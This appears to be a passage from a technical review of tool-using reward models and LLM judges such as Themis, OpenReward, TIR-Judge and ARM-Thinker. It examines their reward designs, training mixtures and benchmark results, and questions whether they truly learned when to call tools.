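The result on TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, is stronger. Each reward model scored every answer option separately. Themis gave the correct option the highest score on 36.8% of questions, compared with 30.7% for the plain 7B model, a difference of about 50 questions, or 2.6 standard errors. On a translated set of Chinese trick questions full of puns and false premises, Themis scored 73.3% and the plain model 68.0%.

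The transcripts show Themis using search sensibly on TruthfulQA. For a question about what the physics laboratory CERN did in 2012, it searched to check the discovery of the Higgs boson. It gave that option 6.96 points and scored the three others, including one that CERN had ended the world, below −21. For a question about aircraft trails, it searched Google and then Wikipedia before scoring the option that they consist of water vapour. TARA's multi-tool category contained only calendar and weather calls, so Themis may not have copied this combination directly.

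Even so, TruthfulQA resembles the factual questions that make up most of TARA. The comparison also does not isolate the effect of the tools, because Themis writes out its reasoning and the plain model does not. Training on GPT-4's rationales may account for some of the six-point difference.

None of these experiments gave Themis an unfamiliar tool. The single-tool models would have made such a test easy. For instance, a model trained only with Wikipedia search could have received a description of Google Search and the questions that go with it. Li and colleagues list expanding the range of tools to hundreds or thousands as future work.

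FC-RewardBench, a benchmark that Agarwal and colleagues built to test reward models, includes unfamiliar functions. Each of its 1,500 items has a user's request, a list of available functions, a correct call and an incorrect one. A reward model passes an item if it scores the correct call higher. Twenty-five models produced the incorrect calls. The most common error, found in 650 items, is a wrong value for one of the inputs.

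Reward models that do well on ordinary text gave inconsistent results on this benchmark, while all six large language models used as judges scored above 80%. Even if Themis scored well on it, that would show only that Themis can grade calls to unfamiliar functions, not that it can make them.

### OpenReward and its bonus for the right search tool

Hu and colleagues trained OpenReward, a judge that compares two long answers, by reinforcement learning instead of imitation. OpenReward is built on Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct and can search a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, a collection of arXiv research papers, and PubMed, a database of medical literature.

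The researchers generated the 27,000 training pairs automatically. For each pair, they asked a language model to write a question based on a document from Wikipedia or the scientific or medical literature. A language model then answered the question twice, once with the document and once without it. They treated the answer written with the document as the better one.

The reward for each attempt is:

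R = R_verdict + λ × R_tool if the verdict is correct, and R_verdict alone if it is wrong

R_tool is 1 for a correct tool choice and 0 for an incorrect one, and λ is normally 0.5. Hu and colleagues don't define a correct choice in the main text or the appendix. Every question comes from a document in a known domain, so the simplest label would be the search tool for that domain. If they used that label, the bonus teaches the judge to match domains to tools, much as TARA does.

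Their system prompt already assigns research and everyday questions to different tools. It encourages the judge to search whenever it needs evidence and tells it to stop after two failed attempts. The printed version has no command for the medical search. The user prompt tells the judge to support its verdict with evidence "from the search results", which assumes that a search has happened. Tool calls on a new benchmark could therefore come from the prompts as well as from anything the judge learned in training.

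The bonus also rewards searches that don't change the verdict. OpenReward makes five attempts at each question, and training strengthens the ones that score above the group's average. Suppose a question is so easy that all five verdicts are correct, and three attempts use the right search tool while two use none. If attempts without a search get no bonus, the three with a search score 1.5 each and the other two score 1. The average is 1.3, so training strengthens the attempts that searched.

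Dividing each difference from the average by the standard deviation gives about +0.8 for the attempts with a search and −1.2 for those without. Training then pushes the judge to search on a question where it didn't need to. Under the ideal rule, which subtracts a penalty for each call, training would push the judge not to search.

Hu and colleagues tried three other versions of the reward. When they removed the tool bonus and rewarded only correct verdicts, the judge avoided searching, wrote shorter responses and became noticeably less accurate, a pattern they call "lazy searching". When they gave the bonus even for wrong verdicts, the judge searched excessively in training and evaluation. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 while still requiring a correct verdict made no significant difference. The two settings averaged 89.6% and 86.9% in that comparison, both below the 91.33% that the paper reports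 for the finished judge.

The "lazy" version suggests that the base model could not already tell when to search. Searching was valuable on these questions, so a model with that ability should have received more reward for searching, and the verdict reward alone should have strengthened the habit. Deng and colleagues' code judge also made fewer calls when they rewarded only its verdicts, although its lopsided training data explains much of that. Qwen-2.5-7B may instead have searched too clumsily at first for its searches to raise the reward. In either case, the amount of searching followed the design of the bonus, and there is little sign that the judge learned on its own when searching was useful.

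### A 37-point lead that nearly disappears

On 2,000 new pairs from its three training domains, OpenReward chose the better answer 91.33% of the time, averaged over the domains. RRM-7B, a judge of similar size that uses no tools, did so 54.32% of the time. The 37-point gap combines the effects of the tools and of training on this kind of pair.

A comparison with RM-R1, a judge without tools built from the same base model as OpenReward, partly separates the effect of the training data from the effect of searching. Further training on OpenReward's 27,000 pairs, still without tools, raised RM-R1's score by about 14 points, from 54.17% to 68.00%. OpenReward scored about 23 points higher than that. This gap is an indirect estimate of what searching added, because the two judges also had different earlier training.

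Some of the 14 points may come from learning what the losing answers look like. In an example pair from Hu and colleagues, one answer opens with a statement that the provided information does not cover the topic, so it will rely on its own knowledge. A judge can guess from that sentence alone which answer was not based on a document.

The scores of much larger models also suggest that these pairs are unusual. On the 1,000 medical pairs, DeepSeek-V3.1 agreed with the label 33% of the time without tools and 34% with them, while Gemini 2.5 Pro agreed 36% of the time without tools and 42.4% with them. Guessing would give 50%, so both models preferred the answer written without the document more often than not. Hu and colleagues would attribute this to the difficulty of checking long answers from memory. Some answers written without the document may also have been better, in which case a judge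 that learned to match the labels would gain accuracy only on these pairs.

Hu and colleagues tested reward models on unfamiliar material from PandaLM, a benchmark for comparing replies to instructions, and RewardBench, which covers areas such as chat, reasoning and safety.

| Judge | Uses tools | Training pairs | PandaLM | RewardBench | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenReward | Yes | 27,000 | 79.42% | 77.66% | 78.54% |
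| RRM-7B | No | 420,000 | 77.74% | 78.54% | 78.14% |
| JudgeLRM-7B | No | 100,000 | 72.37% | 74.45% | 73.41% |
| Prometheus 2 | No | 200,000 | 72.80% | 71.55% | 72.17% |
| RM-R1 | No | 72,000 | 72.71% | 68.34% | 70.52% |

OpenReward's lead over RRM-7B shrinks from 37 points to 0.4. If both benchmarks had 2,000 items, the size Hu and colleagues list for RewardBench, the standard error of the 0.4-point lead would be about 0.9 points, and the two judges would be statistically indistinguishable.

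OpenReward reached this level with a fifteenth of RRM-7B's training data, and it scored five to eight points higher than the other three judges. Hu and colleagues also found that the training sets of JudgeLRM and RM-R1 overlap substantially with the RewardBench test, while OpenReward's hardly does. Those two judges therefore had an advantage on RewardBench but still scored lower than OpenReward. OpenReward's ability to judge answers extends beyond its training domains.

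The paper does not establish whether the model's searches contributed to these good results. It attributes them to practice on long and difficult answers and to the ability to reason over retrieved evidence, and only the second involves tools. It reports no call rates for PandaLM or RewardBench and no run with searching disabled. It also gives no scores on these benchmarks for the untrained base model or for the version of RM-R1 trained on the same 27,000 pairs. The RM-R1 score would have been especially useful because it would show how much the same pairs improve a judge that cannot search.

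The lost lead has at least two possible explanations. OpenReward may have searched badly or too rarely on unfamiliar prompts, which would be a failure of transfer. Or searching may not have helped much, since a copy of Wikipedia is of little use in choosing between two programs or two refusals. In that case, a judge that searched only when it helped would rarely search, and would do about as well as a good judge without tools.

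On UltraFeedback, a dataset of varied prompts with several replies to each, OpenReward picked the better reply 75.18% of the time and RM-R1 68.87%. Hu and colleagues then used each judge to select training data for other language models. The 7-billion-parameter model trained on OpenReward's choices averaged 48.03% on three question-answering benchmarks, compared with 47.11% when trained on RM-R1's choices and 45.93% before this training. Both judges' choices improved the model, but neither these scores nor the UltraFeedback results show which choices depended on a search.

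One UltraFeedback transcript shows what a search contributed. The question was how foreign influences shaped Romania's cultural identity. Before searching, OpenReward wrote that answer A was more detailed and gave concrete examples. It then searched Wikipedia on the topic and found material on Slavic influences, which it considered consistent with answer A. It chose A, which matched the label, because A was more detailed and specific. The paper presents this as a case where a search assisted the judgment, but OpenReward had given the same reason for preferring A before it searched.

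## Controlled changes to the training mixture and to tool access

Xu and colleagues, at Google and Emory University, tested how training affected TIR-Judge, the judge that runs Python, more directly than the developers of Themis and OpenReward did for their models. They retrained it on one domain at a time, and separately retrained it on the same data without Python. Training on a single domain transferred poorly, and Python helped on reasoning and instruction following. The experiments measured only accuracy, not when the judge called Python, which the training rules had already largely fixed.

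### The training data

TIR-Judge comes in two sizes, built on Qwen3-4B-Instruct (about 4 billion parameters) and Qwen3-8B (about 8 billion). Its training set has 26,361 examples. In some, the judge scores answers from 1 to 10. In others, it chooses between two answers, and in a few it picks the best of a longer list.

| Domain | Examples | Share | Full reward possible after running Python? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
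| Mathematics | 8,036 | 30% | Yes |
| Code | 6,472 | 25% | Yes |
| Helpfulness | 4,000 | 15% | No |
| General reasoning | 3,590 | 14% | Yes |
| Instruction following | 3,263 | 12% | Yes |
| Safety | 1,000 | 4% | No |

People labelled some of the pairs. For the rest, the researchers had open models write answers and checked them automatically. On instruction-following prompts, a program tested each answer for features such as wording or structure, and the result determined which answer was labelled better. A judge that writes the same program will almost always agree with the label, so this part of the data strongly rewards running code.

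### A reward with a no-tool rule

The reward for each attempt is:

R = R_c × (0.1 + 0.9 × [R_t = 1 and R_f = 1])

R_c is 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. The square bracket is 1 if both conditions inside it hold and 0 otherwise. R_t is 1 if every program runs without an error and the judge makes at most three calls. R_f is 1 if the output follows the required format and, on safety and helpfulness prompts, the judge calls no tool. A correct verdict therefore earns 1 if the judge meets all of these requirements and 0.1 if it fails any of them.

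On a safety prompt with two answers, a judge that guesses without running code earns an average reward of 0.5, while a judge that runs code earns only 0.1 even if it is always right. The designers therefore decided that the judge should never run code on these prompts.

In the other domains, a correct verdict earns 1 whether the judge made no calls or three error-free ones. The only drawback of a call is the risk of a faulty program. Suppose one in twenty attempts that use Python contains a faulty program, regardless of whether the verdict is right. A judge that is correct 80% of the time without Python should then use it if that raises its accuracy above about 84%. This is close to the ideal rule, because this reward, unlike OpenReward's, includes no bonus for the call itself.

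During reinforcement learning, the judge attempts each prompt eight times, and training skips prompts where all eight verdicts are right or all eight are wrong. At this stage, the judge therefore learns nothing about needless tool calls from easy questions that it always gets right.

Xu and colleagues also tried adding the three parts of the reward instead of multiplying them, which lets an attempt earn credit for clean code even when its verdict is wrong. For the 4B judge trained without a teacher, average accuracy on pairs from PPE Correctness fell from 76.3% to 71.6%, while accuracy on IFBench rose from 70.3% to 72.0%. OpenReward searched too much when its bonus no longer depended on a correct verdict, but the TIR-Judge comparison doesn't include call counts, so it is unclear whether that judge also made too many tool calls.

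### Training with and without a teacher

To train TIR-Judge-Distill, the researchers first had a stronger model, Gemini-2.5-Flash, judge the training prompts with code execution. They kept about 10,000 transcripts that earned full reward, fine-tuned the Qwen model on them, and then trained it further with reinforcement learning.

The researchers train TIR-Judge-Zero without a teacher. They first run reinforcement learning on the Qwen model, and the resulting judge makes four attempts at each prompt. They then fine-tune the original Qwen model on only the attempts that earn full reward, and run reinforcement learning again. They go through this cycle twice.

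If several attempts at a prompt qualify, they keep the one with the fewest tool calls and break ties by choosing the shortest. This rule discourages needless calls for each prompt separately, rather than for a whole domain. It can also select lucky guesses. Suppose a judge can't tell which of two answers meets a word limit without counting, and two of its four attempts don't count. Each guess has a 50% chance of being right, so there is a 75% chance that at least one is. A correct guess then becomes the training example, even if another attempt counted properly.

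Neither version is consistently better. When choosing between two answers, the 8B Zero judge scored 75.7% on PPE Correctness and the Distill judge 73.0%, but Distill led on IFBench, 74.3% to 68.9%. The 4B judges showed the same pattern. A judge can evidently learn to use Python productively without a teacher, which suggests that the Qwen models already had some of the ability.

### Training on one domain at a time

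For the mixture experiment, the researchers compared the full 8B Zero judge with four versions, each trained on a single category of data: instruction following, coding, reasoning, or helpfulness and safety. They tested all five judges on seven sets of questions. Five of the sets come from PPE Correctness and cover instruction following, programming, mathematics and two kinds of exam question. The other two are the chat and safety parts of RM-Bench, another benchmark for reward models.

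Xu and colleagues report that training only on chat or only on reasoning transferred poorly across the tests, and that the full mixture generalized better. They attribute the poor transfer to the narrow sets having too few prompts that call for tools, so the judge never fully learned to use them. The exact differences are unavailable because the results appear in a bar chart without printed values, on an axis marked at 25, 50 and 75.

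This fits the chat-only judge well. The reward penalized every tool call in the judge's training data, so the best policy the judge could learn was never to run code. If it applied that policy to mathematics, it would have judged the solutions without any calculation.

The explanation fits the reasoning-only judge less well, because the reward allowed Python on all of its prompts. That judge may have learned to call Python too often, or to write programs that are only useful for checking solutions. It may also have lost accuracy for reasons unrelated to tools.

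There is some evidence that training a judge on a narrow mixture of tasks can make it worse at other tasks, even when tool calls aren't rewarded. *S2J* (2025) describes a judge rewarded for solving problems and judging answers, but not for calling tools. Training only on questions with objective answers raised its accuracy on PPE Correctness but lowered it on subjective tasks. Adding subjective examples improved overall performance without harming the objective results.

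*JudgePanel* (2026) gives the similar example of Skywork-Critic-70B, an existing judge that does well on RewardBench but poorly on JudgeBench. The paper's remedy is to fine-tune a judge on transcripts generated from 200 to 500 human-labelled examples for each new domain. This is practical, but it relies on more training in each domain rather than on transfer.

Some of the advantage of TIR-Judge's full mixture may come from more data rather than more variety. If each narrow run used all the data for its domain, the full mixture had roughly two to eight times as many examples, and the paper describes no control for this difference.

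The full mixture includes examples from every broad domain in the test. A judge trained on mathematics, code and chat may do well on all three by learning a separate habit for each. Only the narrow judges faced unfamiliar domains, and at least two of them did badly. The experiment is therefore better evidence that narrow training fails to produce a general skill than that broad training produces one. Training on the full mixture minus one domain, then testing on that domain, would help show whether broad training does so, but Xu and colleagues report no such run.

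### The same data without Python

In a second experiment, the researchers kept the training data the same and disabled code execution during reinforcement learning. The judge with Python was more accurate on the reasoning and instruction-following tests, but the text-only judge was slightly better on RM-Bench's chat and safety questions. These results also appear only in a bar chart without numerical values.

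This is the best control so far for a trained reward model because it removes the effect of the training data. If training on thousands of relevant examples were the only reason the tool-using judge did better, the text-only judge should have matched it. OpenReward's control was weaker because its judge without tools had a different training history.

The experiment still doesn't measure how much the tool contributes, because Xu and colleagues report no run of the trained judge with Python switched off. Without Python, a judge trained with it may reason worse than one trained without it, although Ma and colleagues' vision models showed almost no such difference.

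The control shows that learning with a tool was worthwhile on familiar kinds of question. Reasoning and instruction following, the areas where Python helped most, supplied much of the training data, so the control also does not test an unfamiliar domain.

The fully trained judge also improved where the reward did not allow tool calls. The table shows accuracy on RM-Bench pairs for TIR-Judge-Zero and for the untrained Qwen models without Python.

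| RM-Bench questions | Qwen3-4B | Zero 4B | Qwen3-8B | Zero 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chat | 75.2% | 77.3% | 78.6% | 80.1% |
| Mathematics | 81.7% | 92.3% | 82.9% | 91.9% |
| Code | 67.3% | 66.4% | 61.6% | 69.0% |
| Safety | 77.1% | 87.3% | 88.6% | 93.9% |

On RM-Bench, the 4B judge gained 10.2 points on safety and 10.6 on mathematics, and lost 0.9 on code. Most of the safety gain presumably came from better judging in text, since training discouraged tool calls on safety questions. Some of the mathematics gain may therefore also have come from better judging in text rather than from Python. The safety gain did not carry over to RewardBench, where the same judge fell from 80.1% to 78.2% on safety questions.

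### Python without judge training

Giving an untrained model the same tool often made it worse. In the table below, each model scores one answer at a time and is counted as correct if it gives the better answer the higher score. A tie counts as half correct.

| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, no tool | Qwen3-8B with Python | TIR-Judge-Zero 8B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PPE Correctness, average | 61.1% | 56.7% | 70.3% |
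| – its mathematics part | 64.2% | 72.4% | 88.0% |
| – its instruction-following part | 57.4% | 34.0% | 77.8% |
| IFBench | 55.9% | 27.1% | 66.8% |
| CodeJudgeBench | 54.9% | 45.9% | 60.8% |
| RewardBench | 79.2% | 78.0% | 81.4% |

On IFBench, access to Python lowered the untrained model's score by 28.8 points. The trained judge scored 39.7 points higher than the untrained model with Python, which suggests that training made a harmful tool useful. Its gain was 10.9 points over the untrained model without Python, which a developer could have used instead.

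The untrained model's 27.1% is also suspiciously low. A judge that gave every answer the same score would get 50%, so checks that failed to separate the answers could not explain it. The model may have often scored the worse answer higher, or some of its attempts may have ended without a usable score. Xu and colleagues saw the second problem with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which sometimes kept calling Python and failed to finish. They report format errors of under 1% for Qwen3-8B, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out. If unusable or missing scores do explain the low result, training partly taught the model to stop and give a verdict.

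The fall is much smaller, at 8.8 points, when the model compares two answers directly. That figure depends on which answer comes first. Swapping the order raises the untrained model's score with Python from 52.5% to 57.4%, but lowers TIR-Judge-Zero's score only from 68.9% to 67.4%.

The researchers conclude that the base models cannot generate code robustly and that reinforcement learning is essential to enabling tool use. Their error counts give only modest support for the first claim. The syntax error rate was 4.95% for the untrained 8B model and 1.20% for Zero, so the untrained model's programs usually ran. The counts may be incomplete, because they include no runtime errors for any model. The researchers also mention programs that refer to undefined variables, which Python normally reports as a runtime error. If the counts are roughly right, training mainly changed what the programs checked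 and how the judge used the output.

Gemini-2.5-Flash, a stronger base model, benefited from Python on some tasks without any judge training. Its accuracy rose from 74.8% to 78.0% on pairs from PPE Correctness, and from 75.0% to 84.0% on the instruction-following part, but fell from 80.0% to 69.5% on RM-Bench's code questions. Because tool use helped in some domains and hurt in others, this suggests that the model did not have a reliable general skill at using tools before judge training.

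### Does IFBench show generalization?

Xu and colleagues cite TIR-Judge's good performance on IFBench as evidence of strong generalization. Most of the instruction-following prompts in training had requirements that a program could verify, whereas IFBench also has many that a program can't verify, such as a request for a particular tone.

The result shows some transfer to new prompts. The researchers removed training prompts that shared any run of eight words with the benchmarks, so the judge was not just repeating memorized answers. But IFBench is a new benchmark in a familiar domain, and it mixes familiar requirements, which a program can verify, with new ones. TIR-Judge could raise its overall score by improving only on the familiar requirements.

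The sizes of the gains are consistent with this. When comparing pairs, the 8B Zero judge gained 22.4 points over the untrained model without Python on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, which has verifiable requirements, and 7.6 points on IFBench. The smaller gain on IFBench could reflect a large improvement on verifiable requirements and little on the others, or a smaller improvement on both. There is no way to tell without separate scores.

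Python is also of little use for judging tone. If TIR-Judge did improve on such requirements, it probably did so by reasoning better in text or by getting better at deciding when not to call Python. The second is the skill in question, but showing that it improved would require call rates for the two kinds of requirement.

One IFBench transcript shows the opposite. A user asked how to learn AI from online courses and wanted a light-hearted, encouraging tone, exactly 150 words, a numbered list with a set format, and at least three uses of the word "AI". The judge planned checks for the length, the list and the word "AI", but not for the tone, which was the only requirement that code couldn't check.

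The judge's program then found no list items in an answer that had seven, because its search pattern didn't allow for the bold formatting at the start of each item. The judge gave the answer 1 out of 10. Xu and colleagues comment that counting the items directly would have been simpler and more reliable. Python was a reasonable choice for the word count but a poor one for the list, so the judge erred both in deciding to call the tool and in the code it sent. In another failure, the judge had to look for a "{keyword}" and treated the curly brackets as part of the word.

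AgentRM, another system in the same comparison, did nearly as well on IFBench without training a judge to call tools. It combines an ordinary reward model's score with correctness checks that follow a prompted procedure. Using Qwen3-8B, it scored 67.0% on pairs, compared with 68.9% for the 8B Zero judge. Its reward model alone scored 62.9%. A score in the high sixties on IFBench therefore doesn't require a learned tool-calling policy, although TIR-Judge was clearly better on the instruction-following part of PPE Correctness, where it scored 80.8% to AgentRM's 73.0%.

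Xu and colleagues also call TIR-Judge "readily transferable to diverse target tasks", based on experiments in which it picked the best of several answers. DeepSeek-Coder solved 285 of 1,139 programming problems with a single answer, 379 when RRM-7B, a judge without tools, chose among several answers, and 448 when the 8B Zero judge chose. The other tests covered competition mathematics and instruction following. These results show that the judge can evaluate answers from models that did not write its synthetic training pairs, but the tasks still come from its training domains.

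### Who decided when to call?

The stated purpose of the varied mixture is to teach the judge when Python is useful and when reasoning in text is enough. TIR-Judge had several cues that made this easier to learn. The reward ruled out Python calls on 19% of the examples. Only one of the judge's two sets of prompts offers Python, and it lists suitable uses, including counting words, checking calculations and running test cases. The other set tells the judge to assess whether an answer is correct and harmless.

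These suggested uses closely match the instruction-following, mathematics and code domains. The second set seems, from its wording, to be written for safety and helpfulness examples, though the researchers don't say so explicitly. If so, the judge could follow the no-tool rule in training by recognizing which prompt it had received, without considering the question.

The paper also doesn't state which prompts the researchers used for each benchmark. This matters for the chat and safety results, where the judge with Python did almost as well as the text-only judge. If the researchers used the prompt without Python on these benchmarks, they had made the decision not to use the tool themselves, and the small difference reflects only how well the judge reasons in text. If they offered Python throughout, the judge had to recognize that these questions didn't need it. That would be more impressive,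 though the judge could still do this by identifying the domain.

Swapping the prompts would be a simple way to separate these possibilities. An experimenter could offer Python on two groups of requests for advice, ordinary ones and ones with a strict word limit. A judge with a general skill would use Python to count the words in the second group and skip it in the first. A judge that had learned to avoid code in the helpfulness domain would skip it in both, and one that responded to the prompt's wording might run code in both.

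In mathematics, code, general reasoning and instruction following, the judge had to decide whether an answer needed a program and, if so, write it and interpret the output. The Python-trained judge's higher accuracy in these areas suggests that it did this productively overall. But the paper gives neither call rates by domain nor figures for calculating the judge's selectivity.

### A single tool

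TIR-Judge used Python in every experiment that gave it a tool, so its results bear only on domain transfer.

Python can't supply all the knowledge a judge needs. On RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the best of several answers, the 8B Zero judge scored 84.1% on mathematics, ahead of Claude Opus 4 at 74.9%. On factual questions it scored 64.8%, far behind Claude's 82.7%. A search engine might have helped with those questions, but we can't tell from TIR-Judge's training whether it could have used one effectively. Xu and colleagues list a wider range of tools as future work.

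## A reward model tested on tools left out of its reinforcement learning

ARM-Thinker, a reward model that judges answers about images and documents, seems to come closest so far to testing tool transfer in a reward model. Its reinforcement learning used only two of its three families of tools, yet its accuracy rose most on the tasks that go with the third, the instruction checkers. But supervised fine-tuning had already trained the model to use instruction checkers. Most of its overall improvement also remains when it has no tools.

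### Twenty-two tools with one calling format

*ARM-Thinker* (Ding, Fang and colleagues, 2025) describes a judge built from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model that reads text and images. The judge has 22 tools. One crops and enlarges part of an image, and two retrieve pages from a long document, either by search query or by page number. The other 19 each check a text for one feature, such as whether its word count falls within a given range or whether every percentage has the required number of decimal places. These checkers return only "true" or "false".

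In one example, a question asked for the zip code to which a consumer complaint form should be sent, and the two answers were 89104 and 89706. ARM-Thinker searched the document and got back five pages, one of which gave a mailing address in Carson City with the code 89706, so it chose that answer. The untrained Qwen model relied on a Las Vegas address and chose 89104.

All 22 tools use the same call format, a tool name followed by structured arguments. A judge that has learned this format from one tool therefore has less to learn about the next. It still has to infer from the new tool's description what the tool does and when it would help.

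### The checkers were in the supervised stage

The table shows the approximate amount of training data from each source.

| Source | Tools | Supervised examples | Reinforcement learning prompts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaVA-Critic, general questions about images | None | 40,000 | None listed |
| DeepEyes, small details in images | Crop and zoom | 4,000 | 20,000 |
| MP-DocVQA, questions about documents | Page retrieval | 1,000 | 4,000 |
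| MM-IFEngine, instructions with constraints | 19 checkers | 1,000 | None |

Stronger vision-language models wrote the supervised transcripts. The researchers kept only transcripts with the right format and a correct verdict, and for the tool tasks they also required successful tool calls.

The supplement to *ARM-Thinker* explains why the last row has no reinforcement learning prompts. The researchers considered the instruction checkers easy to operate and thought the main difficulty was choosing the right one. They report that the judge's tool use "generalizes naturally" to these tasks without those prompts, and they present this as a sign that their approach generalizes well.

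The 1,000 supervised examples make that claim much weaker. If they were spread evenly, each checker appeared about 50 times. Reinforcement learning on other tools may have left this skill intact or improved it, for instance by making the judge more likely to call tools in general, but neither would be tool transfer. The instruction-following score between supervised training and reinforcement learning would show which happened, but Ding and colleagues do not report it.

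The results could include some transfer to new tools. The paper doesn't report counts for individual checkers, so a few of the 19 may never have appeared in the supervised examples. A developer could easily test this kind of transfer deliberately by removing the two checkers for decimal places from both training stages, then testing the judge on instructions about decimal places. Renaming a familiar checker would similarly test how the judge handles a changed interface.

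No published reward model seems to have gone through either test. You et al. classified the tools used by 34 judges and found that most were for code execution or search. They conclude that evaluation has not kept pace with the development of methods.

ARM-Thinker's supervised stage included about 6,000 examples from the tool tasks. This contradicts Ding and colleagues' claim that the model learned to call tools from rewards alone, without explicit tool-use supervision.

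### The instruction-following score

Ding and colleagues built ARMBench-VL, a benchmark with 1,499 items in three parts, to test the judge. In the table, the base model has no tools and ARM-Thinker has all of them. The guessing column assumes that every item outside the four-way comparisons has two possible verdicts.

| Part of ARMBench-VL | Items | Random guessing | Base model | ARM-Thinker | GPT-4o |
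| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small details in images | 550 | 46% | 51.8% | 67.6% | 61.8% |
| Instruction following | 489 | 50% | 45.4% | 73.8% | 69.5% |
| Long documents | 460 | 50% | 41.1% | 52.4% | 58.7% |

The judge gained 28.4 points on instruction following, which was left out of its reinforcement learning, compared with 15.8 on image details and 11.3 on documents, which were included. This is a good result for a skill the judge practised on only 1,000 examples, but the base model started below chance, so part of the gain may come from learning to give a usable verdict at all.

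Instruction following is also the part where choosing a tool is easiest. In one item, the user asks for a story of 120 to 150 words, and the judge has to say whether a given story meets that constraint. The constraint appears separately in the prompt, and one of the checkers tests for it and returns true or false, which is also the verdict the judge has to give. A judge can succeed on such an item by matching the words of the constraint to the name of a checker and copying the result.

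That makes 73.8% look rather low. A judge that always ran the right checker with the right limits should be almost perfect on constraints of this kind. Either many of the benchmark's constraints have no matching checker, or the judge often skipped the check, chose the wrong checker or sent it the wrong arguments. Call records for each item would show which, but Ding and colleagues publish only a few transcripts.

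By contrast, the judge scored 52.4% on documents, only about one standard error above guessing, even though it was trained on page retrieval in both stages. Reinforcement learning with a tool evidently did not guarantee good verdicts on the tasks the tool was meant for.

### Switching the tools off

Ding and colleagues ran both the base model and the trained judge with and without tools. This comparison shows how much the tools contribute, a measurement that was missing for Themis, OpenReward and TIR-Judge.

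| Model | ARMBench-VL | V* | HR-Bench 4K | HR-Bench 8K |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model, no tools | 46.1% | 75.4% | 69.1% | 64.6% |
| Base model, tools | 44.3% | 50.3% | 60.1% | 51.8% |
| ARM-Thinker, no tools | 59.2% | 82.2% | 76.6% | 70.5% |
| ARM-Thinker, tools | 64.6% | 86.4% | 80.1% | 73.7% |

On ARMBench-VL, the judge with tools scored 18.5 points higher than the base model without tools. Without tools, the judge still scored 13.1 points higher, so about 70% of the improvement comes from better judging without tools, and the tools add the other 5.4 points. Ding and colleagues describe the judge's score without tools as comparable to the base model's, which is hard to reconcile with a 13.1-point difference.

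*AgentV-RL* reports a similar result for a verifier of maths solutions. The verifier did substantially better than its base model even without tools, and access to Python improved it further.

The table has no separate score for instruction following without tools, but the averages give a rough upper limit on what the checkers contributed. A 5.4-point difference in the average of three parts is 16.2 points in total. If the tools did no harm on image details and documents, they added at most that much on instruction following. At least 12 of the 28.4 points gained there would then have come from better judging without a checker. The checkers' contribution could be much smaller, since the other two parts may account for most of the total.

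Tools lowered the base model's score and raised the trained judge's, so training did improve tool use, but it is less clear by how much. Ding and colleagues write that the base model rarely called tools, so it is strange that offering them lowered its V* score by 25 points. The tool instructions may have made its answers worse, or failed calls may have left it without an answer. In either case, some of the improvement came only from undoing that drop.

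The paper also doesn't compare the judge with a version trained on the same data without tools, a comparison Xu and colleagues made for TIR-Judge. The 40,000 general examples, which had no tools in them, may explain much of the 13-point gain.

### From judging answers to giving them

Ding and colleagues trained ARM-Thinker to assess other models' answers. V* and HR-Bench instead require it to answer questions about small details in large images, so they test whether what it learned as a judge carries over to solving tasks itself.

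The tool-calling policy does transfer, at least for the crop tool. On V*, ARM-Thinker scored 11 points higher than the base model, gaining 6.8 points without the tool and another 4.2 from using it. V* has only 191 questions, so 4.2 points is eight questions, or about one standard error if the two runs are treated as independent. The tool also added 3.5 and 3.2 points on the two HR-Bench tests, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Across these three benchmarks and a fourth, ARM-Thinker with tools averaged 76.5%, slightly above the 76.1% for Mini-o3, a model trained specifically to answer such questions by zooming in.

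This is transfer to a new role, from judging answers to producing them, with a familiar tool and familiar kinds of image. The crop-tool training data came from DeepEyes, a project that trained models to answer questions about images by zooming in. Ding and colleagues turned its questions into judging tasks by adding a wrong answer to each. To judge such a pair, a model has to find the relevant detail in the image, and it needs to do little more to answer the question itself, so the step from judging to solving is small. The step would be larger for a judge that checks whether a long report is supported by its sources, because finding one unsupported claim is much easier than writing the report.

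### A text benchmark with no trace of the tools

ARM-Thinker's accuracy rose from 47.1% to 59.6% on RewardBench 2, a benchmark for judging text answers. The benchmark has no images to crop or documents to search, so only the instruction checkers, one of the three tool families, could have helped. One of the benchmark's six parts tests precise instruction following, where a word counter might be useful.

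Ding and colleagues do not attribute any of the 12.5-point gain to tools. They do not report how often the model called tools on this benchmark or how it scored with tools disabled. Better judging in text is the simpler explanation, since much of the gain on ARMBench-VL needed no tools. ARM-Thinker also improved on benchmarks of mathematical and logical reasoning, by 10.9 points on WeMath and 8.7 on LogicVista. The researchers credit these gains to the careful analysis that judging requires.

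### What the reward pays for

Reinforcement learning for ARM-Thinker has two stages. In the first, an attempt earns credit for following the required format, plus a bonus, R_try, if it calls any tool. Correctness doesn't count yet. The second stage keeps the credit for format and adds:

- R_a + R_succ for a correct verdict with at least one successful call
- R_a for a correct verdict without a successful call
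- R_try for a wrong verdict after at least one call

Ding and colleagues describe R_succ as credit for calls that contribute directly to a correct verdict. But the formula gives the bonus whenever a successful call and a correct verdict occur together, even if the judge would have been right without the call. OpenReward's bonus for the right search tool had the same flaw.

A small calculation shows how far this departs from the ideal rule. Let a correct verdict be worth 1 and let both bonuses equal b. If every call runs successfully, a judge that calls a tool earns p₁ + b on average, where p₁ is its accuracy with the tool. A judge that doesn't call earns p₀, its accuracy without the tool. Calling therefore pays whenever:

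p₁ > p₀ − b

With a hypothetical bonus of 0.2, a judge that is right 90% of the time on its own would be rewarded for calling a tool that lowers its accuracy to 75%. Under the ideal rule, it would skip the call.

### Does a steady call rate show good judgment?

Ding and colleagues compared this reward with two simpler ones. When they rewarded only accuracy and format, the judge made about 0.7 calls per item and finished at 77.5% accuracy. When they added a fixed bonus for using a tool, calls rose to about 1.15 per item and accuracy reached 78.5%. With their own reward, the judge was most accurate, and its calls settled at about 1.12 per item before falling slightly. They take this levelling off as the key evidence that the judge had learned to call tools as needed.

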